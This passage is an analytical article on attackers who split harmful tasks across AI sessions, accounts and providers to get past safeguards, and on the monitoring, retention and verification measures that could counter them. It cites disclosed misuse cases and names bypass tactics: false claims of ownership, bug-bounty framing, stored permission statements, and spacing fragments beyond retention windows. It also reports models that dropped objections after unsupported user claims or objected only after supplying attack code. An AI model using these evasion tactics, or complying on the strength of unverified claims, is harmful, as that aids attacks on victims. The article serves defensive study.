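This resembles the results of DecompBench, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments. The later requests may also have differed in other ways, since the developer had already seen what Claude refused. The finished malware recorded keystrokes and extracted saved passwords, and a request for either component could justify a refusal by itself. Claude therefore probably misjudged some of the requests it fulfilled.

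Splitting also helped a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group divided the work so no single session revealed its full intent, and concealed what the software was for. Parts of the work resembled ordinary drone engineering because the group built on an open-source autopilot. The safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. It had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, so banning its accounts could not stop it from using the toolkit.

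In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic describes the requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches as "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way to evade European trade controls. A monitor that read each session separately could have detected the scheme from a briefing, but it would have needed a record across sessions to use that briefing to interpret the others. Azarafrooz's 50-item memory helped in a similar way.

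A single exchange can also look harmless when nobody has split a task. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and at least 25,000 users talked to them over two weeks. The studio told users that the service was fully human. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

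### What led investigators to the accounts

The September 2026 report usually states how Anthropic found an operation, though seldom in detail.

| Operation | Spread over | What led Anthropic to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile guidance software, Yemen | many sessions | an internal investigation into suspected weapons work |
| Software for attack drones, Russia | nine accounts | an internal investigation into suspected weapons work |
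| Fake news, Bangladesh | 29 accounts | an internal investigation |
| Reports on dissidents, China | two groups of accounts | shared infrastructure, for the second group |
| Malware, Iran | 16 organisations | not stated |
| Surveillance tools, Iran | 16 accounts | not stated |
| Access for virus researchers | resellers and false accounts | one blocked request |
| Political posts, Kenya | one account | a tip from OpenAI |

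"Internal investigation" could mean that an automated monitor linked the sessions or that an analyst followed up a suspicion. The table therefore offers little evidence for any particular monitor, such as Brown and colleagues' clustering.

The virus research case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The case shows how a check on a single request can provide the first lead for a wider investigation, though investigators would have needed another lead if every request had looked ordinary.

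An operation can use many accounts without splitting up a harmful task. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to avoid usage limits and detection, but each batch of invented headlines was already fake news, so a monitor could recognise the harm from one batch. Linking the accounts helped Anthropic shut down the whole operation.

In June 2025, OpenAI disclosed a malware operation it calls ScopeCreep, which is closer to the attacks in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The developer used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. OpenAI still connected the accounts, so changing accounts after every conversation doesn't guarantee that an attacker will avoid detection.

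Evidence from outside the service can help connect accounts to activity elsewhere. In one case, OpenAI connected several accounts to a single Russian-speaking operator. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious content, so the operator typically asked for building blocks instead. OpenAI associated the accounts with criminal groups because it had seen them post evidence of their activities in those groups' Telegram channel. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of Korean-language accounts whose technical traces overlapped with those in a report by the security firm Trellix.

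Sun and colleagues' argument about two worlds with identical traffic applies only to monitors that rely on that traffic alone. A Telegram post or another company's report can help reveal who is behind the accounts, so investigators may be able to distinguish cases that an automated monitor could not. But such evidence often arrives late, and nobody can collect it for every user.

### Accounts shared by attackers and other people

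Several cases confirm that an account does not reliably identify who receives the answers. One account in the September 2026 report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In Sun and colleagues' terms, this was one linkable group containing many access coalitions.

Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. A French-speaking hacker spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using API keys (credentials that let software use a model) stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacker rotated between keys so that the attack blended in with the owners' traffic. Reviewing all the requests made with one key together would have mixed the attack with an innocent customer's work.

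Correctly linked accounts can also contain harmless work. Anthropic connected nine accounts to the Russian group that wrote software for attack drones, but the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs. Anyone who judged the group by its total activity would have found mostly legitimate work.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that threat actors seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. The platform for virus researchers sent other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. A provider can't see what happens on other companies' models, although a tip may reveal some of it, as OpenAI's did in the Kenyan case.

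### Logs from attackers' own computers

In August 2026 the security research group Cisco Talos published a study of logs from attackers who used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs are valuable because they may include prompts that no provider flagged. However, attackers who carelessly exposed their logs may also have been less careful than others about evading guardrails.

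Talos calls its collection "significant" but doesn't give its total size. For individual cases, it reports five sessions from a bulk-email operation, 64 from a Portuguese-speaking security tester, and two very long ones from a Chinese-speaking operator whose assistant took more than 4,200 actions. Talos also doesn't count how often attackers split up tasks, so the study doesn't show how common the method is.

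Talos describes splitting work across sessions and files as an effective way past guardrails, but it was one of several. Attackers also succeeded by

- claiming to own the systems they were attacking,
- describing the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to report security flaws), or
- storing a general statement of permission that the model would read in later sessions.

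Talos itself writes that most of the time attackers simply told the model they were allowed to do the task, although *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) puts the most emphasis on splitting.

Talos's best example of splitting a task is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran attacks without human help and broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. It divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models refused, and attributes this to guardrails that check each request separately.

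That explanation is plausible, but the logs don't show whether it is correct. The operators also chose their wording carefully, which alone may have prevented refusals. Dividing work among specialised agents is a common way to automate a large project, and another group in Anthropic's report had a lead agent assign reconnaissance work to many others in parallel. The division alone is therefore poor evidence that someone meant to evade a guardrail, and a monitor that treated it as suspicious would flag many legitimate projects.

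Other logs show models failing even when they had the relevant facts. In the bulk-email case, the model first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up. The operator then claimed, without evidence, that they were former users of the site, and the model dropped its objection. It also invented an explanation for file names that suggested they were not. In another case, a model helped someone build a tool for flooding websites with traffic and objected strongly only after it had provided the basic functions. The person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. More context would not have corrected either mistake unless the model had also used better judgment.

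A longer record might still help a monitor check such claims. The email operator had said elsewhere that the same addresses belonged to other companies' customers. The Portuguese-speaking tester acknowledged that a server did not belong to the target, and the assistant later tried passwords on that server. A monitor that compared the statements could have noticed the contradictions. Stateful monitoring could therefore help even when the attacker hasn't split the task into harmless pieces.

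### Attacks that never reach a report

Providers can report only the misuse they find. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The dataset would be the same whether Anthropic had missed no other such accounts or ten times as many as it banned, so it doesn't show what share Anthropic missed.

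Undetected cases probably differ from the known ones. A monitor is more likely to catch an attacker who makes thousands of requests or sometimes asks for something openly malicious. Someone who needs six ordinary answers and collects them over a month leaves much less evidence. The reports may therefore understate how well carefully splitting a task works. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse.

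Occasionally, questions that a provider had not publicly reported come to light after a user carries out an attack. In January 2025 a vehicle exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and its driver died. Las Vegas police later said he had asked ChatGPT factual questions, some about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

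This case is weak evidence about split-up tasks. The public learned of the driver's questions only after the explosion, and there is little evidence that he needed ChatGPT's answers or divided his questions to get past a guardrail. People often ask about one thing at a time because they think of their questions one at a time. If he could have found the same facts with a web search, the case would also not meet the stricter definition of a split-up task, which requires that the attacker need the guarded model's help.

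## What judging the whole costs, and what else could be done

Monitors that link sessions catch some attacks that separate checks miss, but they also block honest users. In Brown and colleagues' larger test, their clustering monitor had a false-positive rate of 1.47 percent. At that rate, a service with a million benign conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them.

### False alarms

Suppose the same service also receives ten split-up attacks a day. At the 65.8 percent recall measured in that test, the monitor would stop six or seven of them. It would wrongly refuse more than 2,000 conversations for each attack it stopped, which few providers would accept.

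But the standard monitor, which reads only one session, caught 55 percent of attacks at the same false-positive rate. Replacing it with the clustering monitor would stop about one more attack a day and add no false alarms. The objection therefore applies to automatic refusal at this threshold, whether the monitor reads one session or many.

The false-positive rate is also measured per conversation, while recall is measured per campaign, and a long campaign gives the monitor many chances to refuse something. If the monitor has an independent 20 percent chance of doing so in each of a campaign's five conversations, it catches 67 percent of such campaigns (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

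A fair comparison would give honest work the same number of chances to be wrongly refused. If 1.47 percent of honest conversations are refused, a project of five conversations has about a 7 percent chance of at least one refusal, and someone with 100 conversations a month has a 77 percent chance. These figures assume that false alarms are independent. In practice they would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as security engineers, so fewer users would be refused, but those users would be refused many times.

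A person could review each flagged case before the provider decides whether to refuse. An honest user would lose some privacy and perhaps some time, but most of the burden would move to the provider. At five minutes per case, 14,700 cases would take 1,225 hours, a day's work for about 150 people. A second, more careful model could reduce the workload. If it cleared 95 percent of the false alarms, 735 would remain, a day's work for about eight people, though it would also clear some real attacks.

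Because a review does less damage than a refusal, a provider can start one on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, where each fragment doubled the odds of an attack and letting an attack through was 100 times as bad as refusing an honest user, refusing became worthwhile at the seventh fragment. If a review is a tenth as bad as a wrongful refusal and reliably recognises an attack, it becomes worthwhile at the fourth fragment, when the odds pass 1 to 1,000.

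Reviews also take time. The provider can hold back the answer until the reviewer decides, which delays honest users, or it can answer first and review later. A later review can still end a campaign that goes on for weeks, but it comes too late if the answer has already supplied the last fact someone needed for a harmful task.

A large service therefore cannot refuse requests automatically if its false alarm rate is near 1.47 percent. False alarms are less of a problem when flags lead to a review, because the provider can limit the number of flags to what its staff can handle.

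### When the whole set is still ambiguous

A review helps only if the reviewer can tell an attack from honest work. Engineers ask for one function at a time, students work through exercises, and researchers look up a method step by step. Someone with a harmful purpose may send the same requests in the same order.

In Brown and colleagues' test, for example, the "attacks" were exercises from security competitions, which they instructed their monitor to treat as forbidden. They say they chose this policy for the test and do not claim that providers should refuse such exercises. A student practising for a competition could send much the same requests as their attacker, and even a complete record of both accounts might not be enough to tell them apart.

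Even when the provider knows that one person received all the answers, it may not know what that person wants them for. This problem differs from the one that Sun and colleagues identified, in which the provider doesn't know who receives the answers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general argument in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is a phishing email, which may mention an urgent deadline and ask someone to click a link, as many ordinary emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model that writes the email. They argue that a developer could make a model refuse all phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

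In their example, the benefit of looking across sessions depends on how the attacker built the web page. If the attacker used the same model, a monitor that linked the two sessions would have access to the malicious part. Otherwise, the provider could examine everything the account had ever requested and find only emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor are nevertheless fairly optimistic about monitoring after the fact. They think it is technically far easier than building safety into the model, because an investigator can judge an account by hundreds of requests instead of one. Investigators may also have outside evidence, such as a disinformation campaign already on social media that contains the model's text. So they argue against relying on the model's own refusals, and their essay partly supports judging requests together.

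More context can also clear an honest user. A request for a password-testing tool looks less suspicious alongside months of work on the same company's security. In Azarafrooz's experiment, the monitor with a 50-item memory raised fewer false alarms than the one that read single sessions, even on permitted work that resembled an attack. An employer may also know things that aren't in any log, such as whether an employee had permission to test a server.

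Ambiguity makes wider monitoring fail only when honest users need the whole set of answers and are otherwise indistinguishable from an attacker. Monitoring more of the same traffic can't help in those cases, so the provider has to serve everyone, refuse everyone, or find out who is asking.

### What providers keep

To judge fragments together, a provider must keep some record of the early ones until the last one arrives. Many business customers have contracts that forbid this. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider processes a request, runs its automatic checks and then discards the text, so a later check can't compare new fragments with earlier ones.

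In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ordinary ZDR for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as espionage campaigns or jailbreaks that try hundreds of small variations of one prompt, shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts.

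OpenAI reached a similar view. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-data-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually, and that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several together. Both companies had a commercial reason to avoid this conclusion, since regulated customers dislike having their data retained. Neither announcement reports how many attacks reviewing interactions together has caught.

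These are the main terms for businesses that use the models through an API:

| Terms | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard | Prompts and answers, for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, ZDR for less capable models | No prompts or answers after it has replied |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models from version 5 | Prompts and answers, for 30 days |
| The same models with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Nothing, if the customer stores the records |
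| OpenAI, standard | Prompts and answers, for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, ZDR | No prompts or answers after it has replied |

The terms have exceptions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows longer storage to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law, and OpenAI also keeps data longer if the law requires it. OpenAI may withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models after written notice. It then stores their content in encrypted logs, which its staff may review only if the law requires it.

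According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a session's text for up to two years if its automatic systems flag the session, even under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract. A false alarm can therefore deny an honest user privacy as well as an answer.

For consumers, the change is smaller. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans, and ZDR never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes. The additional loss of privacy for these users comes from companies linking and analysing records they already hold.

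### Monitoring without reading

Both companies have since designed systems that compare interactions without letting their own staff read them. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps the text on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert. OpenAI can act on the alert, and the customer can appeal by choosing to share more.

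Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can store the records in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags directly to the customer to investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must then provide staff to handle these alerts, so the work of review moves again, this time to the customer.

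This arrangement suits a bank whose credentials someone has stolen, because the bank wants to stop the thief and its staff can recognise unfamiliar work. It would work badly with a dishonest customer, who would receive the alerts about their own attack. Anthropic offers it only to eligible organisations, so its security depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic chooses them. If a monitor can compare records only within one customer's store, it will also miss a task whose fragments were split between two customers.

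In 2024, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described an earlier system, Clio, in *Clio: Privacy-preserving insights into real-world AI use*. To protect privacy, a language model summarises conversations, software groups similar ones, and analysts read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. Clio also leaves out groups that are too small, so that a description can't point to one person. It is useful for finding large patterns of abuse, but leaving out small groups could hide an attacker who sends only six requests.

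Clio also works on batches of past conversations. Brown and colleagues rejected this kind of periodic clustering for live use because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of records, so ten times as many records would take about a hundred times as much computation.

Limiting how long records are kept also gives patient attackers a way to avoid detection. Suppose someone sends twelve fragments, one a week, and the provider deletes everything after 30 days. The provider never has more than five fragments on record at once. In the earlier example, where the odds of an attack double with each fragment, five fragments raise the probability of an attack to only 0.3 percent, compared with 29 percent for all twelve.

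The provider could keep a short record after deleting the text. Even under ZDR, Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers. A running score based on such results misses fragments that look ordinary one by one. A list of the capabilities each user has obtained, like Isak and Dressman's Magnet, would do better and take up only a few bits. But a note that someone has collected half the parts of a phishing attack is itself sensitive, particularly if it is wrong.

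Privacy therefore limits wider monitoring but does not rule it out. With the new designs, a provider can compare requests without giving its employees access to the text, although customers must still trust the automated system and its rules for raising alerts. Stronger privacy also makes split tasks harder to detect, because each restriction on storing or linking requests prevents some fragments from being seen together.

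### Requests that go elsewhere

A provider can link only the requests it receives. In the earlier example, an attacker could split the twelve fragments equally among three companies, sending four to each. Each company would then estimate the probability of an attack at only about 0.16 percent from its own records. An attacker who can do the easy steps with an open-weight model might send a guarded model just one request, for the hardest step.

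Attackers already have such alternatives. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers had been using AI much more often since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

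When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider sees the requests. A reseller of a closed model still sends requests to the model's provider, but under accounts that mix many customers' work. Monitoring across sessions can help uncover a reseller or a stolen key, since the total traffic may not look like any normal customer's. Anthropic lists the theft of customers' credentials among its reasons for retaining data. Finding the reseller doesn't show which of its customers was collecting the pieces of a harmful task, though closing the reseller's accounts stops all of them for a while.

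Providers could also share what they know, as OpenAI did when it tipped off Anthropic about the political posts in Kenya. But a company can send a tip only after it becomes suspicious, so fragments that look ordinary to every company lead to no tips. To combine such weak evidence, the companies would have to exchange records about large numbers of people whom none of them suspects. They would also need to recognise the same person under different accounts. This would intrude on privacy much more than a system run by one company.

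If an open-weight model can complete a task alone, wider monitoring can't prevent the harm. It may inconvenience attackers, but they can switch to the open-weight model. Limited reach is a weaker objection for tasks that only the strongest closed models can do, because attackers still need access that the provider controls. Which tasks these are keeps changing as open-weight models improve.

### Defences where the harm would happen

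Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can stop a phishing email regardless of who wrote it or which model they used. The NCSC's advice also applies regardless of the attacker or the model. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

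These defences avoid several of the problems above. A company that protects its own servers doesn't need to know which provider's model an attacker used or to link the attacker's accounts. It also sees the attempted break-in itself, which is much less ambiguous than a request for code. The NCSC adds that current AI hacking tools are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although future ones may be quieter.

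Everyone who might be attacked has to bear the cost of downstream defences. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this cost to the rest of society is great, and that the developers who profit from AI have no legal duty to pay it. Defenders may also be slow. The NCSC warns that an attacker's software can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, and that many organisations will not fix such weaknesses in time.

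Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little cybersecurity risk from automated vulnerability finding. In 2026 Brown and colleagues wrote that language models find thousands of severe vulnerabilities. This weakens the claim that the extra risk is small, but not the argument that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse.

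*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used. Where to put a measure also depends on whether a later defence exists. A spam filter can still stop a phishing email, whereas for a biological weapon the later barriers are the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. If a model made that work much easier, a provider would have more reason to intervene early, even if that meant more false alarms.

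### Verified access

A provider can also ask people who need sensitive help to show who they are and what they do. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model in two versions. Fable is generally available and has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, as Anthropic explained when it announced version 5.2 of both in November 2026.

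Verifying users provides information that no analysis of their requests could. The earlier example had one attacker and about 100 specialists with identical needs among 10,000 users, so at most about 1 percent of the users a monitor flagged would be attackers. If 90 of those specialists move to a verified service that the attacker can't join, one attacker and ten specialists remain on the general service. About 9 percent of flagged users there would then be attackers, even with the same monitor.

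Sun and colleagues' formula shows the same benefit for refusals. In their worst case, a service with ten honest requests for the least popular fragment had to refuse all ten to be certain of stopping an attack. If nine of those requests move to the verified service, the general service only has to refuse the remaining one. It can be strict about sensitive fragments because most people with a good reason to want them can get them from the verified service.

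Someone still has to judge the applications. A large security firm can easily prove what it does, but a student or an independent researcher may not be able to. Strict rules would also shut out some of the honest people they are meant to serve. For example, a scheme limited to countries where Anthropic offers Claude would have excluded the life scientists who used the virus research platform, although Anthropic didn't claim that they intended harm.

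Verified users can also misuse a model or lose their credentials to someone who will. Anthropic therefore keeps the 30-day retention requirement for Mythos 5.2 as well as for Fable 5.2, unless the customer uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Monitoring verified users is easier in one respect, because a monitor can compare an account's requests with the work its owner described when applying. But detecting when a biologist's account begins to collect the parts of a cyberattack still requires examining more than one request.
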